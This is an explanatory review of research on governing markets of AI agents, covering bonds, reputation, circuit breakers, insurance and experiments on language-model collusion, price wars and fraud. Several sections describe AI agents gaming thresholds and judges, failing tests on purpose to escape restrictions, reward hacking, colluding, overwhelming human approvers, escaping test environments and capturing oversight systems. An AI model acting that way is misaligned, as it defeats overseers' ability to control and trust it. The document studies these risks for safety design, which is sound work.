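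Suppose an agent could gain 30 credits by cheating, and overseers catch one cheat in five. If a caught agent loses its bond but keeps the gain, cheating earns an average of 30 credits minus 20% of the bond. The bond must therefore exceed 150 credits to make cheating unprofitable. In general, a gain of *g* and a chance of detection *p* require a bond above *g*/*p*.

Mistakes by the overseers make this more expensive. If they also take the bond from 2% of honest agents, cheating raises the risk of losing it by only 18 percentage points. The bond must then exceed about 167 credits, and honest agents lose more than 3 credits per job on average to wrongful penalties. If overseers catch only 5% of cheats, the bond must exceed 1,000 credits and the average loss rises to more than 20. Honest agents that earn less than this per job would leave the market. Small firms might also be unable to afford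 the bond.

A smart contract is a program that releases payment automatically when its conditions are met, for example when a piece of software passes its tests. It cannot assess whether a market analysis is sound, so Jacobs and his co-authors propose AI judges that decide whether such work passes or fails. An agent may find it easier to fool the judge than to do the work, so they want independent bodies to provide the judges and test them strictly.

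A good reputation can work like a bond. If a good record earns an agent 5 extra credits on each of its next 40 jobs, the record is worth 200 credits. If cheating would gain the agent 30 credits but carry a 20% chance of losing that record, the average loss of 40 credits would outweigh the gain. But if an agent caught cheating could return under a new name and quickly rebuild its record for 10 credits, the average loss would be only 2 credits.

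Jacobs and his co-authors want each agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent cryptographic identity, listed in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Victims would know whom to hold responsible, and owners could not escape a bad record by starting again. Company law offers a model for harm caused by a whole group, because it can hold a firm liable without finding one guilty employee.

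Reputation is in one respect less informative for AI agents than for people, because an owner can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The agent's track record then describes the old model. A market would have to record such changes and perhaps retest the agent after each one.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading when prices fall too fast. Jacobs and his co-authors want similar rules for agents, with triggers such as a surge in transactions, one group taking over an unusual share of resources, or agents rapidly producing new tools. The first response would be higher charges or speed limits for the agents involved. In the worst case, the market would pause all non-essential activity until overseers had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

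They propose related controls for a group of agents whose gains in ability start to produce further gains. Genewein and colleagues describe how this could happen: agents specialise, their work becomes more efficient, and the resources they save go towards more agents and further specialisation. To slow this growth, operators could cap the group's computing power or switch off tools that let agents modify themselves. They could also divide the market in advance, so that an agent that runs code has to go through a monitored gateway to reach one with access to private data.

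Brunnermeier considers the protection from circuit breakers partly an illusion when AI agents understand the market better than its regulators do. He accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes, because a pause gives people time to work out what is happening and step in. But a clever trader can exploit the rule. It might trigger a halt to freeze out its rivals, or prepare to profit when trading resumes. Traders may also rush to sell before an expected halt and so cause it.

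Jacobs thinks switching off all AI trading could do even more damage. Firms would lose protection against losses halfway through a trade, and the programs that make up most of the market's buyers and sellers would all stop trading at once. Society might come to depend on these programs so heavily that nobody would dare turn them off.

Jacobs and his co-authors anticipate part of this objection. They warn that agents will learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so they recommend hidden triggers that change over time, as in a financial audit. They also want safe procedures for restarting agents after a halt. But Brunnermeier argues that AI systems can infer an unpublished rule from an authority's behaviour unless the authority's decisions are truly random. Occasional random checks might therefore work better than a secret threshold.

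Brunnermeier's own solution is to keep a separate, slower market where people can trade without AI. If the AI market fails, essential business can move there. This fits well with the partial barriers that Jacobs and his co-authors want around agent economies, but dividing the market leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each part, which is a drawback even when nothing goes wrong. Brunnermeier is preparing for an adverse scenario, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

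### Leaks, cheap rivals and capture

A useful agent market cannot be completely sealed, and Jacobs and his co-authors concede that any channel to the outside may let a dangerous capability escape. Threats can also come in from outside, for example when a web page contains hidden instructions that take over an agent. Brunnermeier describes reports from July and August 2026 of AI agents that went beyond the intended limits of their test environments.

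Human approval of important actions is one possible barrier, but a capable group could manipulate the people in charge or send them more requests than they can check. Brunnermeier adds that people who must approve too much start approving everything, and that they cannot really control an action they don't understand. Jacobs and his co-authors recommend starting with small, tightly controlled markets to learn which barriers work.

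Careless agents may also undercut careful ones, because safety checks cost money and take time. Suppose a careful agent charges 12 credits for a job and has a 1% chance of causing 100 credits of damage, while a careless one charges 10 credits and has a 5% chance of causing the same damage. Customers will choose the careless agent if they cannot tell the two apart or if the damage falls on someone else.

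Compulsory insurance could make the careful agent cheaper than the careless one. With premiums equal to the expected damage, the careful agent would cost 13 credits in total and the careless one 15. Jacobs and his co-authors propose this kind of insurance, along with safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. Both require someone to estimate the risk, which the researchers admit is not always possible for complex tasks. A new agent has no history of claims to base its premium on. If thousands of agents run on the same model, they may also all fail at once and leave the insurer unable to pay.

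The protections also need some central administration, which is open to abuse. Whoever runs the directory could shut out a competitor by cancelling its agents' identities, and whoever controls the judges could seize bonds. Jacobs and his co-authors warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might take over these systems and disable them or use them as weapons. They call for ways to keep the administrators accountable and incorruptible, but do not offer a specific design.

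Dividing the power to halt the market helps only up to a point. Suppose five independent bodies share it. If any one of them can order a halt, an attacker who controls one can stop all trade. Requiring all five to agree would instead let that attacker block a halt in an emergency. With a three-vote rule, the attacker would need to control three bodies to do either, but collecting three votes takes time, and a flash crash can be over within minutes.

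## Whether economic incentives restrain misaligned agents

Fees, bonds and reputations work only on agents that respond to gains and losses. A misaligned agent, one that pursues something other than what its owner or society intends, may not respond to them as a person or firm would. Supporters and critics of agent markets disagree most sharply on this point.

### Why money may not move an AI agent

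Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, accept that AI agents resemble the agents in economics textbooks, because both are designed to pursue an objective. But a developer can't put everything that matters into a reward, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee every case, and training leaves AI agents with goals that nobody chose. Hadfield and Koh conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Their example is a language model trained to write insecure code, which suggested hiring an assassin when a user complained about their spouse.

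They also describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves too often, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the sound ones. Prices then stop directing resources to human needs. In every stable outcome, the copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) doubts that any of the tools that keep human agents in line will work well on AI agents. Pay and fines work on employees because employees want money. An AI agent may not want money, and a developer who made it want money would create the conflict of interest that fines are meant to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, and a bonus won't help a customer-service agent that doesn't know the company's policy. People can't keep up with large numbers of fast-acting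 agents, and AI monitors may have the same faults as the agents they watch. Punishing an agent by damaging its reputation works only if the agent cares about its reputation.

### Acting on behaviour

The usual reply, which extends the case for auctions, is that market rules act on what agents do, so nobody has to look inside them. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) take this approach, although Koh also co-wrote the sceptical survey with Hadfield. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on *Distributional AGI Safety* and argue similarly that if training can't guarantee an agent's inner goals, people should change the payoffs of its actions until obeying the rules is its best choice.

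The reply is strongest for rules that an agent cannot break. A payment system that blocks any transfer above 100 credits will stop an agent whether or not it cares about money. A fine only makes the transfer more expensive, so if the agent doesn't care about money, the fine has to work through its owner, who can retrain or replace it.

Bergemann and colleagues describe a flaw in that indirect route. If owners remove only the agents they catch misbehaving, the survivors may be those that misbehave when nobody is watching. This can happen even if no agent understands that it is under selection.

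### Pinter's model of diverted computing power

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks how far prices alone can restrain an agent that cares partly about profit. In the model, a firm's owner gives an AI agent some computing capacity, which the agent splits between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, a measure of apparent success. A coding agent might learn to pass tests without writing software that works. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score, while the owner values only the profit and cannot control the split.

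Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The agent therefore diverts capacity up to the point where one more unit would gain it as much in score as it would lose in expected profit. If it diverts an amount *b*, this means that

*m* × (marginal profit) = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

Marginal profit is what one more unit of useful computing would earn. The weight *ψ* measures how much the agent values the score, and *b*₀ sets how slowly the gains from diversion fade. Finally, *m* is the share of profit the firm expects to keep after allowing for a common loss, a disaster that would hit every firm.

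Suppose *ψ* is 10 and *b*₀ is 1. If marginal profit is 2 and there is no risk of disaster, the agent diverts 4 units, because 10/(1 + 4) = 2.

| Marginal profit | Share of profit expected to survive (*m*) | Capacity diverted (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 4 |

Prices restrain the agent by raising marginal profit. When agents across the economy divert more computing power, firms have less of it for useful work and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer computing power both raise marginal profit, which is the profit from the next unit of useful work. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, halving useful capacity would cut output by only 13% but raise the marginal value of the remaining capacity by 74%. In the table, a rise in marginal profit from 2 to 2.5 reduces diversion from 4 to 3.

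Shared risk has the opposite effect. Diversion makes the common loss more likely, for example when an agent attacks another firm's systems. A one-in-four chance of losing 80% of income reduces *m* to 0.8. The loss would destroy profit but leave the agent's score intact, so useful work becomes less attractive and diversion rises to 5.25. In the last row of the table, the two effects cancel out.

This feedback can produce two different economies from the same agents. If agents expect little diversion, their profits look safe and useful work is worth doing, but if they expect a lot, their profits look likely to be lost and they have little to lose by pursuing the score. In Pinter's example, in which the disaster destroys 99% of output, agents divert either about 3% of capacity or about 87%. His formula puts the chance of disaster at roughly 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. A third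 solution exists at 35%, but a small change in expectations would move the economy away from it.

Agents with a misaligned goal do not always act on it. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, agents divert nothing if *ψ* is below about 0.017, even though they still value the score. Above about 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome remains. A slight increase in the agents' interest in the score could therefore shift a well-behaved economy to high diversion.

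Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the score harder to fake. More verification reduces diversion, but when every firm verifies more, output and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. Without the common risk, firms in the one-sector model would spend slightly too much on verification. With that risk, more verification may or may not leave people better off. People more clearly gain if all firms move a little money from new AI capacity to verification.

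Charges on AI capacity are harder to get right. In an example with two industries, a small charge on the first raises human welfare, but the same charge on the second lowers it, because extra capacity in the second draws agents in the first back to useful work. A regulator who looked at each industry separately would miss this effect.

Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with no second equilibrium. This is weak evidence, because nobody measured what real agents divert, and the low figures mostly reflect the parameter values the language models gave.

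The model does not resolve Kolt's objection, because it assumes that the agent values profit. An agent that cared only about the score would divert everything, whatever happened to prices. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about revenue because revenue funds its computing budget, but that is a guess about future systems.

### Rewards for an agent with unknown goals

Bergemann and colleagues drop the assumption that the designer knows what the agent values. In much of their paper, an agent chooses a quantity and suffers a loss equal to the squared distance from its own ideal. If an owner wants 50 advertisements and the agent would prefer 60, a charge of 20 per advertisement makes 50 the agent's best choice. But if the agent's ideal is 54, the same charge leads it to buy only 44, so the right charge depends on a bias that the designer can't see.

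In their general model, the designer knows neither the agent's goals nor its abilities, but can test it and commit in advance to rewards and permissions that depend on the results. They assume that a capable agent can pretend to be weak, but not the reverse. Their main result is the exact condition under which rewards can make an agent both answer honestly and follow instructions afterwards. The rewards must also deter an agent from combining dishonesty with disobedience, by hiding an ability in the test and using it later.

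Whether testing helps depends on how ability relates to alignment. If more capable agents are also less biased, the designer wants to give them more freedom, so agents have no reason to hide their ability. The designer can then do as well as if they knew everything about the agent. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer wants to restrict them, so they will fail the test on purpose to avoid the restrictions. The best policy is then to give every agent the same permissions, which makes the test useless. Pre-market testing could therefore fail in the case that worries safety researchers most.

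Some of their more encouraging results involve several agents. They show that a weak AI monitor with an unknown bias can still discipline a stronger agent if the designer chooses carefully which rewards the monitor may set. They also show that agents' reports about one another can support any outcome the designer wants, provided that the agents hold different beliefs about each other and that rewards are free and unlimited. The condition on rewards may nearly hold for a training signal, which a developer can increase at will, but it doesn't hold for market credits, because somebody has to pay them.

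Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, look for safety in the differences between agents. They model a user who takes advice from several AI systems, none of which shares the user's goals exactly, and assume that the user's goals are close to some weighted average of the systems' goals. For example, if one shopping adviser overvalues a brand by 5 and a rival undervalues it by 5, the average of their valuations matches the user's.

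Under this assumption, they prove that the user can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser. If bad advice lowers the user's payoff by 2, the average of the advisers' payoffs also falls by 2, so at least one of them loses and would gain by telling the user more. The result needs further conditions on what the advisers know and how the user responds, but the averaging assumption matters most. That assumption fails if both advisers overvalue the same brand, which is likely if they come from the same developer or learned from similar data. The advisers must also compete rather than collude.

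### Collusion and published sanctions

Collusion is a hard case for market-based safety because it can occur even when every agent is loyal. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs kept prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the programs try too few alternatives, and forcing them to experiment more lowers prices.

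In *Institutional AI*, a companion to the framework paper of the same name, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether sanctions could stop language models from colluding. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI-run firms each made two products and could collude by taking one product each.

To illustrate the temptation, suppose each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

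| | Price of each product | Output of each product | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete in both products | 63.3 | 73.3 | 1,444 |
| Each firm takes its cheaper product | 70 | 60 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round, at its customers' expense. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 here. As with a bond, the fine deters collusion only if it is likely enough, and at this level firms would have to be fined in at least 57% of rounds. With the next-lowest fine, 75% of a round's profit, they would have to be fined in only about 26% of rounds.

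The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with some pairs using the same model and others using two different ones. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each of three set-ups 90 times. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, software monitored their output and applied a published, escalating series of warnings, fines and suspensions, and firms that improved could return to good standing.

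| | Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Published sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

Nobody retrained the models, so the change in rules caused the change in behavior. The written ban had little effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without. The threat of sanctions alone seldom deterred firms, as they received at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs.

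It is less clear why the sanctions worked, because each round the firms also received a notice describing what the software monitored, their current status and how to recover. Some of the improvement may have come from these clearer instructions rather than the fines. A run with the notices but no fines would help separate the two effects.

The software also checked for market concentration and specialisation, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to score collusion. Firms could improve their score by spreading production across both products, even if customers did not pay less. Total profit fell by 16%, which is consistent with weaker collusion, but the researchers attribute part of the fall to the fines.

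### Price crashes and false identities

Agents can also harm a market by competing too hard. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), Karten, Crow and Jin ran a simulated market in which five AI-run firms sold the same product for up to 365 days. Each customer compared a few prices and bought from the cheapest firm. When customers compared three firms, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. Firms had cut prices below cost, and the survivors then raised prices to more than three times cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed.

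Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. With all five Gemini firms under this instruction, bankruptcies fell to 7%. But when customers could compare all five prices, at least 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had the instruction. Any firm with a slightly higher price would lose its customers and still have to pay its daily costs.

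Written instructions helped here but not in the Cournot market. A likely reason is that avoiding sales at a loss helped the firm survive, while obeying the ban on collusion meant giving up profit.

In a second market, twelve seller accounts offered used cars to twelve buyers. One dishonest seller controlled three, six or nine of the accounts and advertised poor cars as good ones. When an account's approval rating fell below 30%, the seller replaced the account with a new one, which started at 80%. The dishonest seller took less than 5% of sales revenue with three accounts and 10% to 17% with nine. With nine, trade also fell by about 40% as buyers grew wary. In a market with six false accounts, telling buyers to check prices and reputations more carefully cut the dishonest seller's share by about 30%.

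Karten and colleagues also retrained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for good results in these markets. In the price-war market, the retrained firms held a steady price, which raised the survival rate of the untrained firms competing with them from 0% to 68%. Fraud detection improved only from 88% to 92%. The retrained model ranked first of 20 on the researchers' overall score, ahead of much larger models, but it had trained on the kind of market behaviour that the score measures.

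*Agent Bazaar* therefore supports changing the agents, by instruction or retraining. Karten and colleagues did not test changing the rules, and kept the one that let a cheat return with a rating of 80%. The permanent identities that Jacobs and his co-authors propose, or a lower starting rating, might have reduced the fraud more than any amount of training for buyers.

### Profit-seekers and hidden goals

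The experiments also provide little evidence about the agents that worry Hadfield, Koh and Kolt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told their firms to maximise profit, and Karten and colleagues designed the dishonest seller to cheat, so each agent pursued a goal that the researchers had given it. A fine is likely to influence an agent told to make money, but an agent with a hidden goal might behave well only until it finds a gap in the monitoring.

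Simulations can't establish how long the sanctions would keep working. Real owners would change their agents' models and instructions to get around the rules, whereas the retrained Qwen model faced opponents that never changed. The simulated firms also had no real customers or money to lose. Bergemann and colleagues note that some models can tell a test from real use, so good conduct in a simulated market may not carry over to a real one.

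Researchers could test this more directly by training agents to pursue a hidden goal, placing them in a market with and without fines, and measuring how much harmful behaviour the fines prevent. If the agents moved the behaviour to where the monitors could not see it, Kolt's doubts would look justified. If harmful behaviour declined there too, the case for incentives would no longer depend on agents already wanting to make money.
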